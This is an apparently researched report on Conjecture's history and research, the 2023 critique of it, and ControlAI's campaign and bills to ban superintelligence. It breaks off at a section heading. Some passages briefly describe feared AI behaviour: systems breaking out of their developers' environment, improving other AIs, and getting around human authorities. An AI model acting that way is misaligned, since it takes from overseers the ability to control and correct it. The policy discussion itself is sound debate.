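# Researchers who left Conjecture and the ventures they went on to lead

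## What was Conjecture, and what became of it?

Conjecture was an AI safety company in London. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in March 2022 to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Leahy was its chief executive until March 2026, when he announced that the project was ending. Several of its staff went on to found or lead other organisations. The most prominent is Andrea Miotti, Conjecture's former head of strategy and governance, who founded the campaign group ControlAI. Leahy now works there too.

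The founders wanted their research to be relevant to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all tasks, and they thought time was short. In its launch announcement on 8 April, Conjecture (2022) endorsed the "scaling hypothesis", roughly the view that neural networks keep getting more capable as developers make them bigger and train them on more data. The founders expected the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI about as capable as people at all kinds of tasks) to come from existing machine-learning methods. They therefore concentrated on "prosaic" alignment, which works on current kinds of systems without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. Their underlying concern was extinction risk, the possibility that advanced AI leads to the death of all humans.

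### Why a company

Most of the early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that Leahy and Black co-founded in 2020 to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 in the open. According to Conjecture's *Our Story*, two of the group's language models, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, were the largest open releases of their time. Alfour came from cryptocurrency, where he had run a firm of more than 30 people that developed core software for the Tezos network.

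Alignment research has no obvious customers, and much of the field relied on grants. The founders chose venture capital because they thought this funding could grow faster. They reasoned that a company with products would appeal to many investors, so they could choose those who supported the mission, and that steady money would let researchers develop an idea over years. They also kept complete control of the company. The backers they named were Nat Friedman, a former head of GitHub; the investor Daniel Gross; Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe; Arthur Breitman, a co-founder of Tezos; the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy; and Sam Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Conjecture raised roughly $10 million in 2022.

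Conjecture had not yet decided what it would sell. A footnote in *We Are Conjecture, A New Alignment Research Startup* mentioned an interface to useful models, interpretability tools or some other software service as possible products. The founders added that they didn't intend to push the frontier of AI capabilities and didn't think they would need to do so to make a profit.

### The first agenda, and the founders' verdict on it

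The opening research programme had three strands. The first was a new view of language models, in which a model like GPT is better understood as a simulator than as an agent with its own goals. Given a prompt, it can play out many different characters or processes, and the goals belong to those. The second was interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. The founders wanted methods that would scale to models with billions of parameters, such as training one language model to label another's neurons, or finding where a model stores a fact and editing it there. The third was the history and philosophy of alignment, which meant comparing the field's rival approaches and revisiting ideas that researchers had dropped too early. Adam Shimi, previously an independent researcher, was to run an incubator for newcomers alongside this work.

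Conjecture shared little by default, although its founders had publicly released GPT-NeoX in February 2022. They worried about infohazards, knowledge that does harm by spreading, such as a finding that helps someone else build a more powerful model. Every publication had to pass an internal review, and in July 2022 Leahy made public the infohazard policy that bound all employees. The policy kept projects in silos, so staff might not know what their colleagues were working on, and made Leahy the coordinator with access to everything.

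After eight months, the founders wrote in Conjecture's November 2022 retrospective that most of their work had "not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem". They judged interpretability work by whether it let researchers do something they couldn't do before, and their own main result did not. It concerned polysemanticity, the tendency of a single neuron to respond to several unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units of explanation. The interpretability team proposed instead using polytopes, which are regions in the space of a network's internal activity, and found less polysemanticity in them than in neurons. But nobody could say how to use this finding to interpret a network better, and the founders considered its practical value at the time negligible.

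The founders were also critical of the essay *Simulators*, which set out a new view of language models. It had taken months and was popular, but experienced researchers with their own intuitions about such models hadn't found it helpful. The founders thought the philosophical work had mostly pointed to the hard part of the problem. Many organisations had praised the infohazard policy, but none had publicly adopted anything similar, and the founders knew of only one that had done so privately.

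Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) posted a copy of the document to the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site. In a comment there, Ben Pace welcomed their willingness to distinguish between shipping things they liked and making progress on alignment. The document is unusually candid for a company that was trying to raise money.

Money was much of the trouble. The founders had spent a long time courting the charitable funders of alignment research, and for a few months had shaped their research to be easy for those funders to understand. The retrospective came out twelve days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. By then the founders thought they should have built products and gone to venture investors sooner, and they were setting up a separate product arm, Lemma Labs. They had also changed their minds about whether AI developers and researchers could coordinate, an idea they had dismissed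 in March but were working on directly by November.

### Cognitive emulation

Because the founders had too little money to pursue several research agendas, they had decided to focus on one. They published it on 25 February 2023 under the name cognitive emulation, or CoEm. The post, which LessWrong's *Conjecture (org)* index lists under Leahy and Alfour, describes a plan to build AI that reasons in bounded, human-like steps that people can follow.

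Leahy and Alfour proposed building a "boundable" system, one whose makers can predict the limits of what it will do, rather than trying to build an aligned AGI directly. They considered boundability far simpler than full alignment and a useful step towards it.

Human-like reasoning was supposed to help because nobody can follow how an ordinary language model arrives at its answers. Developers can train the model on human ratings of its answers, but Leahy doubted that this changes the underlying process. He told Time magazine that month that it was like putting a smiling mask on something alien, and that the mask slips when the model gets an unexpected prompt. If he was right, a long record of good answers is weak evidence of what a model will do in a new situation, and the problem gets worse as models get stronger.

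If a system reaches its answer by the kind of steps a person would take, and each step is open to inspection, its abilities and mistakes should stay close to a person's. A supervisor can look for the step where the reasoning went wrong. The plan calls for emulating human reasoning, not copying a brain neuron by neuron. It is closely related to process-based supervision, in which developers train a model on how it gets to an answer as well as on whether the answer is right.

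This also explains why CoEm displaced the earlier interpretability work. Interpretability researchers try to work out what is going on inside a finished network, and eight months of that work had produced nothing Conjecture could use. A CoEm system was supposed to be built so that people could understand it. In a later talk at MIT, Leahy went further and argued that interpretability research would by default probably be net dangerous.

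The bound is hard to keep. If the system's parts are opaque language models, something has to guarantee that they actually reason in the steps they display, and that the whole system doesn't become more capable than the people it imitates. The second problem, whether anyone can build a system exactly as intelligent as a human and no smarter, came up when Leahy discussed the proposal in June 2023 on the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* Outside readers asked for a concrete research path and the strategic assumptions behind the plan. By that June they had not received an answer, and Conjecture was withholding technical details under its infohazard policy.

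### The 2023 critique

That month, a group of anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture on a forum for the effective altruism movement, from which the company recruited heavily. They advised most people to work elsewhere and funders to withhold funding.

The critics' first charge was that the research was poor. They thought all of it combined would not amount to a workshop paper, the lowest tier of academic publication in machine learning, and that Conjecture's posts left assumptions unstated and picked evidence selectively. The founders had already conceded much of this, but they believed they had spent too long on polish, whereas the critics found many of the posts hard to understand. The critics were also sceptical of cognitive emulation but had little to go on, because few details were public.

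Critics objected to Conjecture's commercial incentives. Venture investors owned around a third of the company and the founders controlled most of the votes, so no outside body could step in if profit and safety conflicted. The critics estimated that about a third of the staff were working on products. Conjecture had released one, a transcription tool called Verbalize, which already had several competitors. The critics feared that a successful product would attract rivals using stronger models, and that Conjecture would then have to train stronger models of its own or pay the companies it was warning about. They also thought that growing to at least 22 people before finding a promising line of research would make it harder to change course.

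The most serious charges concerned Leahy himself, and the evidence for them varies widely. In 2019, as an undergraduate, he had claimed to have replicated OpenAI's GPT-2, but his model was much weaker. The claim is on record, and he had publicly admitted the error. The critics also held that EleutherAI under his leadership had sped up the AI race, in particular by supplying many of the first recruits of Stability AI, a company that releases its models openly. This is an argument about EleutherAI's effects, and Leahy's defenders could point to the safety research that its open models had made possible. The critics also wrote that Leahy described the company differently to different audiences, stressing products to investors and safety to charitable funders. They relied on sources who had asked for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot check this charge.

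Conjecture's leadership called the document a hit piece and declined to answer it point by point. They agreed that the research output had been weak and noted that they had said so themselves. They also accused the critics of using private discussions with funders from August 2022; the critics replied that more than 90% of their material was public information or their own impressions. The leadership saw the dispute as political, because many safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area were on good terms with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Conjecture was not. They wrote that anyone who cared about stopping the race should "push for a ban on developing superintelligence" and oppose the companies trying to build it.

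Other researchers disagreed about these criticisms. One with no stake in the company argued that Conjecture was making many quick attempts in the hope of one large success, so a lack of early results proved little. He added that some of its preliminary interpretability work had led independent researchers to change direction, and that current and former staff remembered Leahy being frank with investors about his motives. Another answered that funders have to judge a team by something, and that it is reasonable to presume venture capitalists want profit. A friend of Leahy's from EleutherAI was not persuaded by the attack on his character, but he too was disappointed by the research and thought only a few of the posts were as good as he had expected from that team. The complaint about honesty was never settled in public.

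### From research to policy

Conjecture carried on for almost three more years. In February 2024, on its second anniversary, Leahy (2024) wrote that it had grown from seven people to 20 and had advised politicians, among other things. In December 2024 the company published a roadmap for what it now called "cognitive software". Leahy had meanwhile become a public campaigner. He signed the March 2023 open letter calling on AI companies to pause training their largest models for six months, and around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, he worked with ControlAI to press for a halt to AGI development.

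Many of the people who had shaped the early company left. They included Miotti; Shimi, who had run the incubator; and Lee Sharkey, an interpretability researcher who worked on polytopes and was lead author of Conjecture's post on sparse autoencoders. Sparse autoencoders are small networks trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features that researchers hope are meaningful. The two people who shared the pseudonym janus, under which they wrote *Simulators*, also left.

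In March 2026 Leahy published *Conjecture: A Retrospective* on his Substack, Expedition to the Far Lands. He announced that the project was ending and that he was joining ControlAI, which he had previously advised, as its US director. ControlAI's profile *Connor Leahy* describes him as now focused on policy solutions to the threat from superintelligent AI. In the US, ControlAI briefs members of Congress and their staff on extinction risk and argues for a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence.

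## Why did Andrea Miotti move from Conjecture to ControlAI, and what does he propose?

Andrea Miotti worked in policy consulting before he joined Conjecture. According to the business directory The Org, he worked on technology policy in Brussels for BCW, a communications firm, until June 2022, when he moved to Conjecture and took charge of strategy and governance. Online directories give conflicting accounts of his training and earlier jobs, so these details are less reliable than what he has published under his own name.

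Conjecture was talking to policymakers before ControlAI existed. The anonymous *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, published in June 2023, described this outreach as mostly Leahy's. ControlAI's own *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling* dates the group's founding to October 2023, at most a few weeks before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park.

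Two papers from that month show that Miotti's roles at Conjecture and ControlAI overlapped, at least briefly. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) lists Conjecture as his only affiliation and gives a Conjecture email address for him. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) lists both organisations and gives a ControlAI address.

Miotti's roles at Conjecture and ControlAI overlapped, and there seems to be no public statement of when or why he stopped working for Conjecture. The Org's undated profile lists him as an adviser to Conjecture, which would fit a gradual exit, but this is weak evidence. A copy of *Taking control* dated September 2025 still lists both affiliations, though its text is plainly from 2023. In late 2024, the hosts of the podcast episode *A narrow path to a good future with AI, with Andrea Miotti* introduced him only as ControlAI's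 founder and executive director. His official ControlAI biography does not mention Conjecture.

### A likely reason

Miotti's published work suggests why someone in his position might have preferred campaigning to building AI systems. In the MAGIC paper, he and his co-authors named cognitive emulation as one possible safer design, but wrote that such designs "cannot compete with black box systems with increased amounts of compute" (the computing power used to train a model). They argued that the unsafe systems will win in a competitive market.

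That conclusion is awkward for a Conjecture executive to sign. If it is right, only a rule that binds every developer would stop others from building a dangerous AI, even if Conjecture succeeded completely at building a safer one.

Leahy was more hopeful about the market. In Conjecture's February 2024 anniversary post, he called cognitive emulation "the AI businesses actually want to buy", because companies want a system that reliably carries out instructions. He reported that work with the first enterprise customers had begun. The two views can both be true, since a bank might pay for reliability while the most capable model still comes from whoever trains the largest black box. But selling to the bank would not address the danger both men saw in that black box. This explanation for Miotti's move is an inference from what he published in 2023, and he may have had other reasons.

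### How separate were the two organisations?

Unlike the venture-funded Conjecture, ControlAI is a nonprofit. ControlAI's *About Us* describes it as a company limited by guarantee in the UK and a 501(c)(4) in the US, a status that allows it to lobby, and names Miotti as founder and chief executive. Accounts differ on whether Leahy co-founded ControlAI or only advised it before he joined the staff in 2026. Alfour also appears as an adviser. The host of ControlAI's *Avoiding Extinction with Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy* presented Miotti and Leahy as the heads of separate organisations.

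Conjecture and ControlAI overlapped much more in people and ideas than in legal structure. In October 2024 Leahy, Alfour and Miotti co-wrote *The Compendium*, a long guide for general readers that explains why they expect superintelligence to end in extinction. *The Compendium* argues that developers don't understand modern AI because they train it on data without designing its inner workings. It also argues that once such systems can do AI research themselves, they could improve faster than people can follow. The three writers see no method for controlling the result and no sign that the companies racing to build it will stop on their own, so they conclude that the public and governments have to intervene. Since the leaders of both organisations wrote the guide together, agreement between Conjecture and ControlAI shouldn't count as two independent opinions.

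### The 2023 plan: a cap and a single laboratory

Miotti first argued against voluntary commitments. Before the Bletchley summit, Anthropic had adopted a "responsible scaling policy", under which a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and promises stronger safeguards as those abilities appear. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Akash Wasil objected that this gets the burden of proof backwards. Development continues until someone shows that a model is already dangerous, whereas the builder of a nuclear reactor has to show beforehand that it is safe. They also argued that the tests would need a complete list of dangerous abilities, which nobody has, and that a company could set its policy aside if it judged that a competitor posed an unacceptable risk.

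Instead they wanted governments to ban anyone from training an AI system with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), which they described as roughly the size of ChatGPT. OpenAI had probably already exceeded that with GPT-4, so the cap would have held the largest models at or slightly below their existing scale.

There would also be a second threshold below the cap. Developers between the two would need to convince a regulator that their system was safe, for example by showing that it couldn't deceive people on its own initiative or that bypassing its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. Developers below the lower threshold could carry on as before. Miotti and Wasil admitted that experts did not know how to provide this kind of proof, so in practice the middle tier might have been nearly as closed as the top one.

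They also wanted a "kill switch", meaning a tested procedure for halting a training run or withdrawing a model in an emergency. Governments would hold drills every few months. In one suggested exercise, officials would have OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

Only the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be allowed to train models above the cap. Hausenloy and colleagues described how it might operate. Member states would run a highly secure laboratory, cut off from the internet, where researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4. They would try to make these provably safe before building anything slightly stronger, and would stop whenever they couldn't. Cloud-computing providers in member countries would block other training runs above the cap, and members would restrict exports of advanced chips to countries that stayed out. All members would share the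 benefits, which the three expected to come first from narrow systems for science and medicine.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a monopoly on advanced AI and assumed that it might eventually build very powerful systems. They acknowledged several weaknesses in the plan. A single centre might be slower at safety research than many competing groups, and letting every country take part would make secrets harder to keep. They did not address whether states would agree to any of it.

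Under the timetable in *Taking control*, one leading country would adopt a national cap and draft a treaty. A second summit would consider the treaty six months after Bletchley, and most major AI powers would sign within a year, but no such treaty followed.

### *A Narrow Path* and the turn to prohibition

Miotti's next plan, *A Narrow Path*, came out in October 2024, the same month as *The Compendium*. It has three phases. In the first, Safety, countries would pass laws meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. The second, Stability, would add international institutions to keep those laws from collapsing under rivalry between states. The third, Flourishing, would use the time gained to develop a science of measuring intelligence and methods for engineering safe AI, with the goal of "transformative AI" under human control.

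The first phase contains the concrete prohibitions. Miotti and his co-authors would ban superintelligence, AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can break out of the environment their developers run them in, and "unbounded" systems, whose abilities nobody can reliably predict. Conjecture had hoped to sell bounded systems, and Miotti now wanted the law to require them.

After this he increasingly argued for the ban by itself. His October 2025 article in TIME called for a global movement to prohibit superintelligence. The magazine illustrated the print version, *The AI Ban We Need* (2025), with the ozone hole, a global threat that countries had stopped by acting together. In May 2026, Miotti argued in The Spectator article *We are closer to AI extinction than we think* that AI systems were becoming threats in themselves, apart from the people who might misuse them. His example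 was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit serious security flaws in every major operating system. That September, in the TIME article *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), he urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot".

In comments on the forum LessWrong, Miotti wrote that powerful AI would still exist under a ban on superintelligence and would still disrupt society, so people would need new institutions to cope with it. The ban would also need permanent upkeep as technology changed. He was unsure whether anyone should ever build superintelligence, even under proper institutions, but held that an enforced ban has to come before any plan to build it safely. He was more cautious here than in 2023, when the MAGIC proposal already included a laboratory to do that work.

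### Does the argument hold?

Miotti's case begins with the claim that superintelligence could kill everyone and that nobody knows how to control it. He supports this mainly with expert opinion, above all the 2023 statement in which leading researchers and the heads of the main AI companies called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. The statement is good evidence that the danger deserves serious attention, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is. ControlAI has also sometimes overstated expert opinion. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. ControlAI's campaign page presented the same range as an admission by all the major AI labs that AGI could wipe out humanity, although the estimate came from one executive and a catastrophe on that scale might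 not cause extinction.

In their 2026 plan for ControlAI, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour also claim that not building superintelligence is the only way to avoid extinction that experts can truly agree on. In a footnote, they say that some experts have ideas for building it safely, but that none has broad support. That lack of support is a fair reason for caution. Still, even people who think a ban is unworkable or unnecessary can agree that superintelligence won't kill anyone if nobody builds it.

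It is hard to define what to ban, because developers can't be certain what a new model will be able to do until they have trained it. A law against "superintelligence" might therefore take effect only after someone had built one. Miotti has proposed regulating things that officials can check earlier. Compute is the simplest, because large training runs need thousands of specialised chips in a few big data centres. But Hausenloy and colleagues conceded that better algorithms let developers get the same ability from less compute. They proposed to keep lowering the cap on compute, which would subject more and more ordinary research to it.

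The ban on AIs that improve other AIs avoids this problem but creates another. When a LessWrong reader found the ban too onerous, Miotti replied that it covers only "found systems", which developers obtain by mathematical optimisation, and not code that people write. He thought this spared most harmless software. It probably does, but language models are also found systems, so the ban would stop AI companies from using their models to help build the next ones. Companies would resist the ban most on this point.

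Enforcement depends on rival governments. A commentary by The CRL on the call for a moratorium judged it unrealistic, for now, to expect the US, China and Europe to agree on one while some of them race to build AGI. Miotti counters in the subtitle of his June 2026 essay, *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, uses the same reasoning to argue that Britain should ban superintelligence at home and then gather a coalition.

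This works only for governments that already believe the risk is high. A government that puts the risk at 1% and expects its rival to cheat may decide that racing is safer. Miotti, Amadori and Alfour partly accept this, since they expect countries' interests to align only as long as the risk of extinction is significant. That is why they put so much weight on persuading politicians first. The ozone comparison is of limited help here, because manufacturers could replace the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and no army's strength depended on them.

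The three writers foresee an expensive mix of incentives and penalties for countries that refuse the ban. Either the US and China must both come to see the ban as in their interest, or its supporters must be strong enough to deter the other countries. Amadori and his co-authors have also explored how middle powers might form a binding agreement to prevent superintelligence, which would at least let the effort start without the superpowers. Nobody has shown that such a coalition could stop a determined superpower. Miotti and his colleagues put the chance of getting an international ban at about 10% if ControlAI had $50 million a year. They said this figure came mostly from gut feeling.

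Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation has raised a different problem. In response to an open letter that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it could be built safely, he asked how anyone could prove it safe without building it first. According to Marketing AI Institute, Ball concluded that governments, which already control armies and police, would end up creating an approved institution to build it. He thought this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". His objection applies almost exactly to MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues partly answered it with their plan to prove each model safe before making a slightly stronger one, but that plan does not address the concentration of power. Miotti's later position avoids the problem by leaving open whether anyone should ever build superintelligence, which means the ban may never end.

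A long ban would also have major drawbacks. In 2023 Miotti stressed that a cap would not affect the vast majority of AI work, including cancer detection. By 2026 he and his colleagues were more direct about the losses, writing that a ban would, at a minimum, significantly slow general-purpose AI and give up economic and military advantages. People who might have benefited from faster medical research would be among those who lost out. Miotti also accepts that a successful campaign could strengthen people who want to ban other technologies. He would regret that but considers it better than extinction, and he says the risk is one reason ControlAI talks only about superintelligence.

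Some people who share Miotti's fears would accept less than he proposes. In July 2026 six writers, among them the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the AI 2027 scenario, proposed stretching the development of superintelligence over many years. Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted Larsen as suggesting perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Their plan would give society time to work on the dangers but still end with superintelligence. Miotti would object to promising that outcome in advance, because nobody can know that ten years will be enough to deal with the dangers.

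## How does ControlAI campaign, and what has it achieved?

ControlAI campaigns mainly by sending staff to tell lawmakers in person that superintelligence could cause human extinction. From October 2023 to mid-2024, it ran three successive campaigns. Its *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025), a submission to the US government, lists this early work as recommendations for the Bletchley summit, criticism of the EU's draft AI Act, and a push for laws against deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people). Since the end of 2024, ControlAI has worked only on extinction risk.

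ControlAI began briefing British parliamentarians in November 2024, and in March 2025 it published its method as a plan that anyone could copy, *The Direct Institutional Plan*. Campaigners first design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. Then they inform everyone involved in the democratic process, including legislators, civil servants and journalists, and try to persuade them to take a position. In *Designing the DIP*, ControlAI complained that existing plans dealt with only parts of the problem, and did so "secretively, slowly, and undemocratically".

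### Briefings and signatures

In Britain, ControlAI's staff wrote, without an introduction, to every lawmaker and briefed those who agreed to meet. At the end of each briefing, they asked the lawmaker to support a public statement. Each new signature was meant to make the next lawmaker more comfortable signing.

Miotti and colleagues compare this to a sales funnel, in which a company counts how many people pass each stage and works on the stages where it loses them. They like it because a recent graduate can take charge of one number and try to raise it. Once signatures were coming in steadily, they added a harder target, the number of times a briefed lawmaker publicly mentions AI extinction risk or the need to prevent superintelligence. By April 2026 they had counted 21 such mentions in Britain.

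They believe the main obstacle is ignorance. By that April they had held more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, and they report that most of the people they met had never heard anyone explain the extinction risk.

The British statement is much milder than ControlAI's own goal. Its supporters acknowledge that leading scientists and AI executives have warned about extinction, and agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. They call on the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The statement does not mention a ban, so a lawmaker could sign it and still vote against one. Backers of the Canadian version go further and want Canada to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime that would prohibit superintelligence. ControlAI won support for that version from Conservative, Bloc Québécois and independent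 members of parliament, several senators, and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell.

The number of British supporters passed 100 by December 2025. ControlAI (2026) reported more than 110 the following March. Miotti has since cited more than 130 lawmakers without saying which countries they serve in. In April, he and his colleagues had given one count of 120 supporters and another of 110 British supporters, so the larger totals probably include people from other countries.

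ControlAI reports that about one in two of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support its campaign. But in March 2026 its website listed more than 150 parliamentarians briefed and more than 100 supporters, which works out at about two thirds. These are rounded minimums, and some supporters may have signed without a briefing, so the true share could well be nearer half. Even half is high for a group that started with no political contacts. The rate probably won't hold for the rest of Parliament, though, because lawmakers who accept a meeting about extinction are likely to be more open to the idea than those who ignore the email.

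### Canada, Germany and the US

ControlAI had fewer than 15 people in 2025, and it expanded abroad with one staff member each in Canada and Germany. In the first months of 2026, the number of lawmakers it had briefed in those two countries rose from about 50 to more than 100. By April, the staff member in Canada, who had never worked in policy before, had briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year.

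ControlAI's leaders have also testified before Canadian parliamentary committees. Leahy and Alfour appeared before the House of Commons ethics committee in December 2025, and Miotti did so in March 2026. In April, Leahy appeared before the Senate committee on transport and communications. ControlAI says its briefings led to the hearings on AI risk. Committee members also called witnesses from other organisations, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the same risk.

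In the US, ControlAI reports briefing over 100 people in Congress since mid-2025, counting both members and their staff. By April 2026, its staff had personally met only 18 of the 535 members, though they had also met people from more than 90 congressional offices. One person did most of that work over five months, which is a good pace.

### Letters and paid videos

To put outside pressure on lawmakers, ControlAI built an online tool that helps people write to their representatives. By April 2026, about 30,000 people had used it to send more than 200,000 messages, most of them to US politicians. The group also had 180,000 email subscribers, about 2,000 of whom had agreed to spend five minutes a week helping the campaign.

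ControlAI finds many of these people through online video makers, some of whom it pays. The Washington Post covered this in an April 2026 report, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). The videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel had drawn just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration drew 1.6 million views, and a ControlAI-sponsored episode of the science show SciShow drew 1.8 million. The Post did not report how much ControlAI had paid. By ControlAI's count, it had worked with video makers on 14 videos, some of them unpaid, for channels with more than 20 million subscribers in total.

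Miotti told the newspaper that there was a "massive awareness gap with the public", and that people now got much of their information from creators. The view counts are real, but they don't show that viewers were persuaded. Hank Green, the presenter behind SciShow, said he leaned towards thinking it "silly to think AI would kill us", although he took the other views seriously. The same report cited research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, which found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI.

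### From signatures to bills

ControlAI's campaign has not yet changed the law, but it has led to activity in the British Parliament. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. In March, a supporter of the campaign submitted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. The amendment would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI models in an emergency.

ControlAI then wrote a whole bill, with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it as a private member's bill, the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, on 8 September 2026. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would curb the development of systems that can seriously damage national security because they can neutralise or get around human authorities. It would also restrict precursor technologies, create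 criminal offences, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Private member's bills rarely become law without government support. MLex, a regulatory news service, noted that lawmakers often use them to raise awareness.

The first US bill to ban superintelligence came the same month. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled the legislation on 23 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

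Their bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit their plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it to the public. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The new department would work with the State Department on international agreements for a ban.

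Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence very broadly, including any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban would therefore cover systems that only match people, and on a strict reading it might cover some existing models.

The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and Congress has not passed it. Republicans control both chambers, and President Trump opposes such limits. The week the bill was unveiled, he told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the same risks, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". If the bill does not pass before the current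 Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

ControlAI's role in the US bill is unclear. It had been briefing Congress for more than a year, and said in September that it was working with legislators outside Britain on similar bans. But neither Roll Call nor Cappelletti mentions the group in reporting on the bill, and there were many other influences. Sanders had appeared in a widely watched video with Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI can evade human control, and AI company leaders were also asking Congress for rules. Crediting ControlAI would require confirmation from Sanders's or Casar's staff that its briefings had shaped the bill, or wording in the bill that came from ControlAI's drafts. ControlAI also publicly backed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give the US government a way to intervene quickly against a rogue system,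 but so did several other groups.

The evidence on signatures is better, since ControlAI asks for them at the end of its own meetings, but it lacks a comparison with lawmakers who haven't been briefed. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared ControlAI's recruitment rate and staffing with those of eight other British campaigns, including Greenpeace's Climate Vote. That helps to show whether ControlAI recruits efficiently, but not whether its supporters would have spoken up anyway as AI became bigger news. ControlAI could test this by randomly choosing half of the lawmakers who agree to a meeting, briefing that half first, and comparing what the two halves say and how they vote over the next few months.

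### The $50 million proposal

ControlAI can't offer donors a tax deduction in the US, where it is free to lobby, or in Britain, where it is not a registered charity. Its March 2026 summary of the previous year's work names no donors and gives no spending total, but calls the budget small compared with the scale of the problem.

On 21 April 2026, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour asked for far more money. They thought $500 million a year would raise the chance of a ban to about 30%, from the 10% they expected with $50 million. They considered the $50 million figure very rough and thought the right one could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million. They asked individual donors who could give at least $100,000 to get in touch.

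ControlAI argues that it can grow because its method depends on a repeatable process rather than rare talent or political connections. Its best example is Canada. With $50 million, it would hire about 18 people to brief Congress, enough in principle to meet every member within three to six months. Around six more would work on state legislatures. It would also match its British effort in every other G7 country and the EU institutions. It chose the G7 because these are the most powerful countries it is confident campaigners can influence democratically, which leaves out China.

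About $16 million would go on advertising. The three writers expect this to buy between 700 million and 5.3 billion views at typical YouTube prices. Near the bottom of that range, each US adult would see about three advertisements, but the writers think people need to see a message seven to ten times to remember it. They would therefore focus on a smaller audience, for example by reaching a tenth of adults about 30 times each.

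They also hope to grow from 180,000 supporters to 2 million within a year. About 2% of subscribers currently act on each appeal. At that rate, 2 million supporters would send 40,000 messages per appeal, or only about 90 for each of the 435 House districts if spread evenly. The plan therefore focuses on selected states, where politicians might receive enough messages to notice.

Fifty million dollars is little for a national political fight; campaigns over abortion spent roughly $400 million in 2024. Miotti and his co-authors think they can manage with less because almost nobody wants to die, so no large interest group should oppose them. This is too optimistic, because opponents can deny that the danger is real or argue that a ban would let China win. They also have money to make that case. Miotti himself has pointed to an industry-backed political fund that raised more than $125 million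 to oppose candidates who favour AI regulation.

Readers on LessWrong questioned the odds. The version posted there was first titled *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, and one commenter called this clickbait, since the only support for the number was a footnote about gut feeling. Another thought the chance was enormously overestimated and asked for a record of past forecasts. One of Miotti's co-authors replied that two of them had guessed separately and reached similar figures. He had started to estimate the chance of passing each obstacle, but stopped because he worried that adding more obstacles would lower the result arbitrarily. The three later changed the title.

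That worry is reasonable, but the obstacles help in judging the 10% figure. The footnote lists six, from keeping a healthy culture during very fast growth to winning over or deterring the major powers. For a 10% chance overall, ControlAI would need an average chance of about 68% of overcoming each obstacle, given success at those before it. That looks very high for the last one.

Another commenter feared that the campaign could backfire. Early warnings about AI had helped inspire the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and politicians who learned how powerful AI might become could decide to race for it. The co-author replied that those companies' founders were entrepreneurs and researchers behaving as such people normally do, whereas governments spread decisions among many people, which should favour caution. Trump spoke about winning in his UN speech five months later, which fits the commenter's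 fear better, though nothing suggests that ControlAI had prompted him. A third reader wanted at least 90% of the growth to be in the US, because he doubted that Congress would follow an example set by Britain or Canada. The writers thought that two or three highly motivated middle powers could still start negotiations.

### The charge of conflation

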